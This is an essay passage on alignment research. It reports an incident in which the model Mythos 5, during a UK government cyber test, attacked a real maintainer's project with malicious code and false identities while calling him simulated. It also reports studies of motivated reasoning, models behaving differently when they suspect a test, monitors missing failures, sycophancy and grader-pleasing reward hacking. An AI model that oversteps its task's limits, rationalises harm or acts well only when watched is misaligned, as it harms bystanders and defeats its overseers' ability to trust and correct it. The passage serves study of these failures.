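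This study covers a far wider range of real requests than any laboratory test. But the researchers counted the values that appeared in Claude's answers, which may differ from whatever produced them. A sycophantic model could also sound professional and caring. A model's behavior is more revealing when one of its stated values gets in the way of a task.

### An attack that the model said would be harmful

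In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and used false identities to press for the code to be accepted. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

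During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated people who were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether clearer evidence would have stopped it. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

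After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits. Even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

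The models could say what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway, which partly resembles MIRI's contraception argument. But people who use contraception understand what sex is for while they ignore that purpose, whereas Mythos 5 gave its correct answers in response to separate questions. While attacking, it often asserted that the people were simulated, or did not consider possible harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that fails to use what it knows is different from one that knows and does not care, but the maintainer is no safer with either.

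Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They called this motivated reasoning. In a separate set of incidents involving its models, Anthropic found similar faults, which it described as biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the conduct in the institute's test to be severe.

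Mickey's broom also went wrong by pursuing a task too narrowly, so the Mythos 5 case weakens Barnett's claim that the old picture of rigid goal-seeking does not fit language models. But nobody had told the broom to care about the floor, and it had no way to work this out. Mythos 5 could state the missing limit when asked, and it usually followed the limit when given it as an explicit instruction, even though the model had ignored the facts that implied it.

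Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need detailed information about the training to check. Anthropic may have rewarded the model on long tasks mainly for completing them. If so, the mistake would be in the reward, as it was in the training runs that taught o3 to side with its grader, and the attack would be a failure of specification after all.

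This possibility complicates the 2023 dispute. A programmer who writes a utility function by hand can ask separately whether the function is right and whether the machine pursues it. Those questions are harder to separate for a trained model, because its goals depend partly on what its developers rewarded. An omission from the reward may later look like a lack of concern in the model.

### Why observation leaves the dispute open

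A few alarming incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed. After an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

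Deliberate tests give researchers a proper sample, but the tests have to establish what a model would do given the chance, which UK AISI considers much harder than measuring what it can do. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in the replayed incident that did not attack, but its reasoning contained more signs that it suspected an alignment test, which may partly explain the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. In a separate evaluation listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

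A good result may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, as Soares warned in 2015. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the people in the replays really were simulated, and a model that suspected this may have thought the attack harmless. The institute still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because in July Mythos 5 also claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real.

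MIRI also worried about machines that could prevent people from correcting them. Current models are skilled at attacking computer systems, but OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Models' everyday good behaviour could come from values close enough to ours to remain safe in more powerful systems. It could also come from what *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes as a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second in their 2025 book, while the essay takes their concern seriously but finds it less worrying than they do. The two kinds of model might behave alike until one was powerful enough to resist correction and faced situations very different from its training.
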